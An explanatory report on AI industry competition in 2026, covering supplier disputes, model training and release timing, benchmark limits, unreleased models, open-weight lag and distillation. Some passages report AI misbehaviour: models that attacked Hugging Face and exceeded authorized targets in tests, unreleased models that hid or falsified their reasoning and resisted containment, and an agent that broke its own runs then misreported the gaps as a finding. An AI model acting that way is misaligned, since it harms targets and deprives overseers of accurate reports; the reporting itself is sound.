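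On August 28, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying Cursor and proposed November 12 as the final day. Cursor would get no new OpenAI models in the meantime. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* gives distrust as the reason. Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI are now part of SpaceX. OpenAI also had only a limited time to cancel its contract with Cursor after the change of ownership, so it couldn't wait a year to see how SpaceX behaved.

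Musk admitted that xAI had used distillation, training Grok on OpenAI's outputs. In *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), the market research firm IDC considers the risk real, because Cursor produces many answers of the kind that would help train a coding model. Nobody has accused Cursor of misusing them. IDC also points out that the decision helps Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. Since both motives lead to the same decision, outsiders can't easily tell how much each one counted.

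By contrast, Tom Brown, another Anthropic co-founder, said the company would provide more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor. Anthropic is usually stricter with competitors. According to The State of AI, it revoked OpenAI's access to Claude in the summer of 2025, and in January 2026 it cut off xAI engineers who had been using Claude through Cursor.

This time Anthropic had a good reason to avoid a conflict. In May 2026 it agreed to pay SpaceX close to $45 billion for computing, or about $15 billion a year, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*. IDC thinks that access to SpaceX's chips may matter more to Anthropic than competition from Cursor and Grok. Cursor also brings Claude many customers.

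### Do plug-ins lock users in?

Lock-in means customers stay with a product they would otherwise leave because switching is too difficult or expensive. Cursor's case suggests that switching between models can be easy. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models made up only about 5 percent of Cursor's AI traffic, according to Gear Live (2026), so most users would hardly notice if they were gone. However, Truell had good reason to play down the loss. The figure could also understate how much users rely on OpenAI for difficult work if it includes autocomplete, which uses Cursor's own models and runs constantly as people type.

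Users can still use OpenAI's models in Cursor. On its help page, OpenAI tells them to enter their own API key, a code that lets a program use the models at the key owner's expense, or to install an extension that runs Codex inside Cursor. Popular AI (2026) warned in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* that a key doesn't replace everything, because some of Cursor's most convenient features work only with models that Cursor supplies itself.

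Programmers can change models without leaving Cursor, but there is some evidence that companies are also leaving the tool itself. The Next Web reports that businesses have been moving to open-source coding tools that send each job to a cheaper model, and that Cursor's price increases drove some of them to switch. A few claim to have cut their costs by 97 percent, though that figure probably reflects how expensive their old setups were more than what a typical company would save.

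Switching models is unusually easy in coding, because the work sits in ordinary files that any tool can open and a programmer can often run a test to see whether the new model's code works. A law firm can't test a contract that way, but Harvey, which sells to lawyers, still avoids relying on a single supplier by using both OpenAI's models and Claude.

Companies may be reluctant to switch assistants completely because no developer's lead lasts long. Suppose a firm with 200 employees would need two hours per person to reconnect its services and learn a new assistant. At $50 an hour, switching would cost $20,000. If the new assistant saved the firm $15,000 a year, the switch would pay for itself after 16 months. By then the old assistant might well be better again, since a place on the OECD's frontier typically lasts only a few months. It can make more sense to keep both assistants connected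 and give each job to whichever is better at the time. MCP makes this cheaper because both can use the same servers.

All of this evidence comes from businesses, most of them in software. Maria has no technology department to keep a second assistant ready for her. Reconnecting the reservation service would take her a few minutes, so the plug-in would do little to keep her from switching. She would be much more reluctant to lose the small things her assistant has learned about her family over two years, and an open standard for tools doesn't require anyone to transfer them.

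## How a new model is built and when it is released

A customer with two connected assistants can send each job to the one with the better model, so a developer that stops improving soon loses work. Producing the next model takes a year or more, including the wait for chips. Money and pressure can greatly shorten some stages but barely affect others.

### From chips to a pretrained model

The slowest step is building the data center, which comes before any training and usually takes more than a year. It needs land, a power supply, cooling and chips that other companies also want. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, calls GPT-6 Astra OpenAI's first "Stargate" model, after the data center program that OpenAI announced in January 2025. Astra came out on September 3, 2026, more than nineteen months later. A developer can get capacity sooner by renting it, as Anthropic does from SpaceX,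 but only if another company started building early enough.

Researchers test ideas on small models before the full training run. If a team thinks more math textbooks in the training data would help, it trains two small models that are identical except that one gets the extra textbooks, and compares them. If the textbooks help, the team repeats the test with models ten times the size, because some improvements fade as models grow. A team can run many such experiments at once, but each larger test has to wait for the result of the smaller one. A team under pressure can skip a round, and this may do no harm. But if it guessed wrong, it finds out partway through the full training run, which is far more expensive than the tests.

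That full run, pretraining, is the stage in which the model learns to predict text. Its length follows from simple arithmetic:

time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved)

Suppose training a model takes 10^26 operations and the developer has 50,000 chips, each capable of 2 × 10^15 operations per second. In practice the chips achieve perhaps 35 percent of that speed, or 3.5 × 10^19 operations per second in total, so training takes about 2.9 million seconds, or 33 days. With 100,000 chips it would take 17 days at best, and probably longer, because the chips constantly exchange results, and the more there are, the more time they spend waiting for each other and the more often one breaks down. The developer can also stop early and accept a weaker model.

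Outsiders can roughly estimate how long the work after data collection takes from a model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a cutoff of April 30, 2026, 18 weeks before the launch. Claude Fable 5.2, from Anthropic, has a June cutoff and went on sale on November 9, according to TrustList's software directory entry *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). Both companies therefore took more than four months to release a model after its training data ended.

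### Reinforcement learning, testing and the first users

After pretraining, developers train the model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks whose results software can score, such as writing a program that has to pass a set of checks, and training makes the model more likely to use the approaches that scored well. Thousands of attempts can run at once, but if a task takes an agent three hours, developers have to wait that long before they can use the first result for training.

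The model usually keeps improving for a while at this stage, so the developer has to decide when to stop, and it can resume training after the launch. OpenAI probably did something like this in September 2026. After a week, it replaced GPT-6 Sol, its cheaper model, with a version that scored four points higher on a widely watched index, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). Pretraining a large model takes longer than a week, so OpenAI must have had the better version nearly ready when it launched the first one and chose not to wait for it.

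Running a standard set of exam questions on a new model takes a few hours. Finding dangerous behavior that nobody has thought to look for takes much longer, and sometimes it turns up only in an accident. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorized target. Without the safeguards of the finished product, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its target 48 percent of the time. GPT-6 Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but the test covers only the kind of misbehavior OpenAI already knew about.

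If a test finds a problem, the developer has to train the model further and test it again, since the fix may have changed something else. A company in a hurry can run fewer tests, give outside experts less time, or test an earlier version while training continues. It can't learn much in an afternoon about how an agent behaves on a week-long job.

Employees are usually the first real users. OpenAI gave its staff Astra weeks before the launch. Its engineers used the model to find out why some coding sessions were slow, and its marketing team used it to edit three hours of video. Anthropic's engineers used Fable 5.2 to move software from one system to another, in projects the company describes as otherwise infeasible. Such work turns up faults that tests miss. It also makes it easier to delay the release, because the developer already gets some benefit from the model. But software engineers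 aren't typical users; few of them, for example, will try to get the model to help with fraud.

Developers then often give a few outsiders early access. Google first offered Gemini 4 Carbon to selected cyber defenders (Levytam, 2026, *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Tops AI Intelligence Ranking*). This gives defenders a chance to find and repair weaknesses before attackers can use the model. The public got Carbon 13 days later, on November 10, according to the Japanese news digest *今週のAIニュース9選* (FORSMILE, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to ordinary subscribers only a few days after the first organizations got it. This stage is the easiest to shorten, because the developer only has to open access sooner.

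A developer may release one version of a model to everyone and restrict access to another. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same model under two names, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, but organizations have to apply for Mythos.

### What a model costs

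If a chip costs $3 an hour to rent, the final pretraining run, which takes 33 days on 50,000 chips, costs about $119 million. The experiments before it, the reinforcement learning after it and the failed attempts can cost far more.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and development and $2 billion on running models for users. Final training runs for the models OpenAI released accounted for a minority of the $5 billion.

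Staff are the other large expense. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Cottier, Rahman, Fattorini and colleagues estimated the full development cost of several models, including GPT-4. Computing hardware made up 47 to 67 percent, research staff 29 to 49 percent and energy 2 to 6 percent. They expected the largest training runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Both estimates describe models from 2024 or earlier, and the balance may have changed since, especially as reinforcement learning has grown. Spending has grown too. Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 alone was $51.4 billion, although that also pays for data centers that run its search engine and serve its cloud customers.

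### The decision to release

By the time a model is nearly ready, the developer has already spent most of this money, whether or not it releases the model. The release date then depends on what the developer would gain or lose by waiting another week.

Suppose a company's new model would earn $30 million for each week on sale. One more week of training and testing would add $20 million to later sales. An accident would cost the company $1.5 billion, and the extra week would also cut the chance of one from 3 percent to 2 percent, which is worth $15 million on average. Waiting gains $35 million and costs $30 million, so the company waits. If a rival then launches a better model and customers start to leave, a week's delay costs $50 million, and the company releases its model at once, even though it is no safer than before.

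If the accident would also cost people outside the company $2 billion, the extra week would save them another $20 million on average. Counting everybody, waiting would be worth $55 million and cost $50 million. The company has little reason to count the $20 million, because other people would bear that loss.

One launch can therefore prompt others from companies whose models are nearly finished. Companies may also hurry to launch first when they expect a rival to release a better model, since a new model gets more attention if it is the best available. In both cases, the launches happen close together.

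Launches could fall close together even if the companies ignored each other. Developers buy similar chips that become available at about the same time, and researchers learn of the same new ideas. Companies like to have something to show before an earnings report or a share listing. And when there are many launches, some will be close together by chance.

### Autumn 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a capability index that combines a model's results on many tests into a single score. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 on October 27, which gives equal weight to four areas: office-type knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. The table shows the main launches of that autumn. Prices are per million tokens, and scores from different versions of the index aren't comparable.

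| Date | Model | Price, input / output | First users | Index score and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | Selected organizations | 61, five points behind Claude Fable 5.1 (before version 4.2) |
| September 30 | Gemini 4 Argon | $4 / $20, half price at launch | Selected users | 53, level with GPT-6 Astra (version 4.2) |
| October 28 | Gemini 4 Carbon | $4 / $20, half price until November 30 | Selected users | 59, first (version 5) |
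| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | General public | 65, first (version 5) |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | Paying users | About 62, second (version 5) |
| November 18 | Gemini 4 Neon | $3 / $15 | Paying users | 61, third (version 5) |

Carbon was in first place for twelve days. If Google had waited for the public opening on November 10, Carbon would have launched in second place, one day after Fable 5.2. But launching early had drawbacks. Developers complained that Carbon wrote two to four times more slowly, according to Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026). Neon, which Google released three weeks later, scored one point higher and took about 21 minutes per task, compared with Carbon's 36, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). By waiting until November, Google could have had one well-rounded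 launch.

The financial calendar explains some of the dates at least as well as the rivalry does. Google announced Carbon about three hours before Alphabet's earnings call. If the aim was to please shareholders, it failed, because Alphabet also reported spending about $9 billion more than it took in that quarter, and its shares fell by more than 10 percent at one point in after-hours trading. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 ten days before its own shares began trading. Forlini (2026) also connects the two events in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*.

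Chance could account for much of the rest. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made roughly ten launches in the 57 weekdays from September 1 to November 18. If each launch had fallen on a random weekday, about two pairs would have landed on the same or neighboring weekdays. At least two pairs did, GPT-6.1 Sol and Argon at the end of September and GPT-6.2 Astra and Neon in November. Google couldn't have built Neon overnight in response to GPT-6.2 Astra, though it may have picked the exact release date because of it.

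Prices are better evidence that the companies watch each other, because a company can change them in an afternoon. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50, the same prices Anthropic charged for Fable 5.1. Anthropic then cut its prices by 20 percent with Fable 5.2 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). Eight days later, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at the same $8 and $40.

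Token prices alone don't determine what a task costs, because one model may write far more than another to finish the same job. Fable 5.2's tokens cost about 2.7 times as much as Neon's, but running it on the index cost about four times as much per task ($26.54 against $6.44). Fable 5.2 tops the ranking, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic, its developer, recommends the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most tasks.

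### How an index can mislead

A single score can hide large differences. Suppose coding counts for a quarter of an index. If one model scores 70 on coding and 50 on everything else, and another scores 55 on everything, both get 55 overall, but a programmer would find the first much better. Carbon took first place in Artificial Analysis' index in October by leading on four of its nine tests, but it trailed Opus 5.5 on coding, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra gained five points overall but none on the separate index for coding agents, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

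The ranking also depends on which tests the index includes. On September 3, Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61 (Artificial Analysis, *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The next day Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced a science test that had become too easy and added harder office tasks. Both models scored 53 on the new version (Le Recul, *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1*, 2026). Argon also scored 53 when it came out, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) placed Google back among the top three developers. Four weeks later, version 5 of the index put Argon seven points behind GPT-6 Astra because the tests had changed, although the models on sale were still the same.

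Even on a single test, a model's score can vary widely with the software used to run it. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of reasoning puzzles, with OpenAI's own software, which passed the puzzles to the model and kept its earlier reasoning. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, noted that it scored 62.7 percent with the test's standard software.

To test models on more realistic work, Epoch AI gives them tasks from its own office, such as designing a chart or planning a research project. Staff grade the results by hand against the standards they would apply to a colleague, and 100 percent means that Epoch could leave the task to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both averaged 65 percent in the October round. Both still failed every task, because someone would have had to find and fix their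 mistakes. In one experiment, Astra set a text limit so low that 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was studying.

The November round compared six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on Epoch's own capability index. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard for an employee. Standard tests mostly have clear instructions and answers that software can mark. In an office, a model also has to work out what matters and notice when its result makes no sense, so it can lead an index and still fail at the job.

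Epoch's verdict won't hold for every employer, though, because it used a small number of tasks and its staff judged the results by their own taste in charts and research plans. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law. It ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but found it bad at software engineering. A law firm and a software company could therefore both be right to choose different models.

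### Models that are not for sale

These rankings cover only models that outsiders can use. In August 2026, anyone comparing OpenAI with its rivals had to judge it by GPT-5.6 Sol, while some of OpenAI's staff were probably already working with Astra. A company ranked third may have an unreleased model that is the strongest in the industry, or it may have nothing better than what it sells, and its rivals can only guess which is true.

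By November, Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the companies. Many employees no longer believed that these models could be released safely. The sources said that the models were difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

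The sources are anonymous, and a company benefits if people believe it has something extraordinary in the laboratory, especially if it has just sold shares to the public. But some evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been unsolved for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. These results make a real gap between unreleased and released models very likely, though they don't show how large it is in other kinds of work. A model that is very good at proofs may be too slow or expensive to answer ordinary questions about a tax form.

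Developers may keep a model internal for reasons other than safety. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026), written when both companies had recently held models back, gives a shortage of compute and the wish to control spending before a share listing as other possible explanations. Releasing a model also lets competitors train on its answers. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a model was held back because it was too dangerous to sell or too expensive to run.

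Holding a model back doesn't remove the danger. The Hugging Face attack came from unreleased models, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, but some employees feared that executives would put profits first.

One proposal is to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell only products built on them, such as tools for scientific research or office work. A drug company could then buy a list of promising molecules without using the model that found them. Artificial Analysis couldn't test that model either, so its ranking would cover only the models that developers chose to release.

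## How new developers enter and catch up

Once a model is on sale, competitors know that what it does is possible, which helps companies that start late. These companies can also learn from a rival model's answers, hire people who have already built a strong model, spend money earned in another business, or continue training a model that somebody else gave away. Many combine these methods.

### Starting a laboratory

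Anthropic's founders left OpenAI with experience that few other people had. Tom Brown, for example, had led the engineering of GPT-3. The company announced $124 million in funding in May 2021 and released Claude to the public in March 2023.

Founders with a similar background now raise far more. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, left the company in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy a month later. In 2025 SSI raised $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, with no revenue and no product, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). Nvidia took a substantial stake in July 2026, and SSI said the money would let it increase its compute tenfold within 12 months, according to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026). By August the company had raised $7 billion and seemed close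 to presenting its first model, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). It apparently hadn't released one by early December.

SSI has nothing on sale, so it can't lose customers when a rival launches a better model, and it can take its time as long as its investors are patient. But it also learns nothing from users, and it can still lose staff, as it did when Meta hired Gross away in 2025.

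Thinking Machines Lab had similar trouble. In January 2026 OpenAI hired back two of the lab's co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, had founded the lab in early 2025 and raised $2 billion that July. Its first product, Tinker, helps customers train open-weight models further. Former Google DeepMind researchers founded Reflection AI in 2024 and raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build open-weight models that could compete with the best Chinese ones.

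A rich company or owner can pay for a laboratory without persuading venture investors, but still has to find the expertise. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 and bought enormous numbers of chips. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 5 × 10^26 operations, more than seven times as many as GPT-5, which OpenAI released a month later. Grok 4 scored 147 on Epoch's capability index and GPT-5 scored 150. Epoch calls both compute estimates speculative, and the scores are close enough that their order could be wrong, but xAI apparently got less performance from its chips than OpenAI did.

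Meta has done better recently. Its Muse Spark model scored 155 in April 2026, one point below OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from the month before. In July, the newsletter *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) covered new models from Meta, SpaceXAI and OpenAI. Amazon, one of OpenAI's largest investors, also builds its own models and released the weights of one, Ergo, on December 1.

### Starting from somebody else's model

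A company without billions of dollars can download an open-weight model and train it further. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5. If each chip costs $3 an hour and performs as in the earlier training example, that training run would cost about $7 million. A company that downloads the model avoids paying for that run and for the experiments and failed attempts before it, so it can spend its money on reinforcement learning for the job its customers want done.

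Cognition, which makes coding agents, trained its SWE-2.1 model from one of Moonshot's open-weight models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Models & labs*, which cites The New Stack. Cognition bought Windsurf in July 2025, a month after Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's access to Claude. Open-weight models reduce this risk because their developers can't cut off access to weights that a company has already downloaded.

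Distillation lets a developer train its model on a stronger model's answers without having that model's weights. A developer that wants its model to solve geometry problems might send 100,000 of them to the stronger model, throw out the solutions that end in a wrong answer, and train its own model on the rest. Worked solutions are much more useful than bare answers because they show each step. OpenAI has hidden most of its models' raw reasoning since o1, partly to keep competitors from using it.

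In January 2025 DeepSeek used its R1 model to train several smaller models that Alibaba had published. The table shows how those models performed, using figures from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | Competition math (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
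| Distilled Qwen, large | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, medium | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, small | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model came close to R1 on the math questions but was 22 points behind on the science questions. The smallest model did little better on the science questions than the 25 percent expected from guessing among four answers.

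Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs for a broad range of tasks several times over, though probably not tenfold. The evidence is thin, but OpenAI's "mini" models, for instance, seem to keep much of the quality of the larger models they learned from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56 percent of the time, though the mini models do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge. Distillation also can't replace all of the reinforcement learning, because a model gets good at long tasks partly by making its own mistakes.

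### DeepSeek and the difficulty of keeping a secret

In their 2024 paper *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj use two ideas from the economist David Teece to predict who will profit from AI. The first is appropriability, meaning how well an innovator can keep others from using what it has learned. A drug company with a strong patent has a lot of it, while a restaurant that invents a popular sandwich has almost none.

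The paper argues that patents do little to protect foundation models. Google researchers openly published the transformer, the design behind most language models, in 2017. Secrecy works better, because a developer can hide its weights and the details of its training data, and some of its knowledge can be learned only by training models. The paper predicts that this protection will weaken as engineers change jobs and skilled people become less scarce.

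DeepSeek's rise showed how quickly a leading developer's advantage can weaken. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it didn't explain how it had trained the model to reason. Four months later, DeepSeek published the weights of R1 and a description of its method. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day because investors feared that good models might need far fewer chips than they had assumed.

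DeepSeek already had experience when it built R1, though. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists DeepSeek V2 (May 2024) and V3 (December 2024) among the important open-weight releases, and R1 was V3 with further training. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations, compared with a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1. At $3 per chip-hour, R1's training would cost just under $5 million. That figure excludes staff and earlier experiments, so it is a poor guide to the cost of starting such a company. Epoch considers many claims about R1's low cost overstated.

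Followers save a lot by knowing what works. A leader may have to try ten ideas to find one that succeeds, while a follower can start with the successful one, even if it has to reconstruct the details. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Compute also gets cheaper over time. If the price of a given amount of compute falls by 30 percent a year, a follower can repeat a leader's $119 million training run one year later for $83 million.

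However, the leaders can read DeepSeek's papers too. Even a follower that learns the full training method on launch day still has to train its own model. If that takes three months, the leader has three more months to improve.

### What followers still lack

Teece's second idea is complementary assets, which are what a company needs besides an invention to profit from it. Azoulay and colleagues give the example of synthetic insulin. Patents on the formulations expired more than two decades ago, but Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate the market, helped by their brands and distribution.

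The paper names six such assets that developers of foundation models need: compute for training, systems for running the model for many users, safety procedures, good tests, training data that isn't public, and data from the people who use the model. It predicts that a few large companies will control most of these, so newcomers will mostly have to build applications on the large companies' models.

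Compute is the clearest obstacle. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI. Even companies that copy a lot need compute for experiments, and both Chinese companies spent much more on experiments than on their final training runs. American export controls make it harder for Chinese companies to buy the best chips, although some get them by smuggling or by renting computers abroad. Epoch doubts that copying and distillation can fully make up for a tenfold disadvantage. It expects the gap between American and Chinese developers to stay or widen over the next two to three years, but is much less sure about the longer run. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI has also said that the gap may be widening.

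Higher pay also helps the leaders keep their staff. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch estimates that the American salary is still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living.

Developers get information from their customers as well as income. If thousands of programmers reject a certain kind of suggestion, the developer of a closed model can see that and train the next version to avoid it. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own server usually sends nothing back to its developer. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on such feedback. Developers of open-weight models can also sell access to them and learn from those users, but they compete for customers with every other company that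 offers the same model.

So far, the 2024 prediction looks partly right. Compute matters as much as the paper predicted, but newcomers have not had to limit themselves to applications. According to the paper, the best hope for open models was a "rogue" technology giant, probably Meta, that would give them away to hurt its rivals. Several Chinese companies with far less compute have instead done much of what Meta was expected to do.

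### How many months behind?

To express a follower's gap in days or months, take the open-weight model's score and find the first day when a closed model on the market had scored at least as high:

lag = day the open weights came out − first day a closed model had an equal or higher score

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates how far Kimi K3.1 Pro lagged behind closed models. Kimi scored 337, a level that a closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, first reached on September 1, 2026. Moonshot published Kimi's weights 64 days later, on November 4.

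The scores have to be on the same scale for this to work, but Artificial Analysis keeps changing the tests in its main index. Raschka therefore uses its Progress Index, which estimates ability with item response theory, according to Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较*. Schools use this method to compare students who sat different exams. It estimates both how hard each question is and how good each student is, so a student isn't penalized for getting a hard exam.

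The lag also depends on which dates are used. Moonshot's customers could use K3.1 Pro on October 23, according to The Next Web, and using that date gives a lag of 52 days. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out. The lag also doesn't predict when one will. Fable 5.2 scored 368 on the same index. If the lag stayed at three months, an open-weight model would reach that score in February 2027, but it could easily take longer.

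Older releases don't show a steady trend. At release, the lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. R1's 130 days are counted from September 12, 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1.

Epoch AI found that from January 1 to May 28, 2026, the best open-weight model was an average of four months behind the best closed model. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model and counted back to the last day when the best closed model was not clearly better. It recalculated both models' scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it won at least 5 percent of these comparisons. This is a generous standard, and the average lag rises to six months if the open-weight model must have the higher score. For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch had found an average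 lag of three months.

Other estimates measure particular kinds of work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of task, in working hours, that they can complete with a 50% success rate. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looks at hacking and computer security. *How far behind are open models?* separates tests with public questions from tests with private ones.

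| Estimate | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Progress Index, best open-weight model on December 3, 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Epoch's index, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter standard) |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public tests | 4 to 6 months |
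| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The last two rows suggest that the usual estimates are too low. A developer can train a model on tasks that resemble the public tests, which raises its score more than its general ability. Closed developers can do this too, but the difference between the rows suggests that open ones do it more. Distillation can have a similar effect if a developer concentrates on the skills that the best-known tests measure, as with the 7-billion-parameter model that was good at math and poor at science.

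All these figures also leave out the leaders' internal models. If Anthropic had a model as good as Fable 5.1 three months before it went on sale, Kimi's real lag behind Anthropic was about five months at release instead of two.

Part of the lag in cybersecurity may be deliberate, since Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data. But a model that is half a year behind can still be harmful. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model in cybersecurity, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

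For many customers, a lag of a few months hardly matters. Mozilla calculates that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can. If the best closed model succeeds at 12-hour jobs half the time, an open-weight model succeeds equally often at jobs of about 7 hours. A company that needs help with one-hour jobs can choose by price. But Interconnects points out that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so open-weight models have to keep catching up.

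### Anthropic's accusation

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with the model. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

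That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which is not unusual for a busy programmer. Anthropic says the accounts stood out because hundreds of them sent variations of the same prompts and concentrated on a few valuable skills, such as coding and tool use. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would produce the kind of worked solutions that are best for training. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

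Anthropic linked the accounts to the three companies through internet addresses, shared payment methods and technical details of the requests. Some of those details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot employees. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still going on. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax allegedly moved almost half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

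The post describes this evidence but doesn't include the records, so outsiders can't check who was behind the accounts. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it competes with all three companies and supports export controls on chips. It argues in the same post that distillation makes those controls more necessary. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic was alleging a violation of corporate law, but the post mentions only Anthropic's terms of service and regional restrictions. Distillation is common and often legitimate, as Anthropic says, since developers use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Companies outside China also use it on rivals, as Musk's admission about xAI and OpenAI shows.

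Even if every detail of Anthropic's account is right, the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the models improved. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens, while about 4 billion are enough to distill R1. At $15 per million tokens, 100 billion would cost $1.5 million, which is very little for so much training material. That much data could well have made MiniMax's model noticeably better. DeepSeek, however, would have collected only a little over 1 billion tokens if its exchanges were as long as MiniMax's. Anthropic says the rapid progress of these companies depends "in significant part" on American models, but its own numbers only weakly support this claim for DeepSeek.

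### Companies that sold, gave up or changed course

Many of the companies that entered early no longer try to build the strongest models. MosaicML released a respectable open-weight model, MPT-30B, in June 2023, and the data company Databricks bought the company within weeks for $1.3 billion. Inflection AI raised the same amount that month for its chatbot, Pi. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection's three founders and most of its staff, and Inflection turned to selling services to businesses. It had talented people and plenty of money, but Pi never attracted enough users to fund ever larger models.

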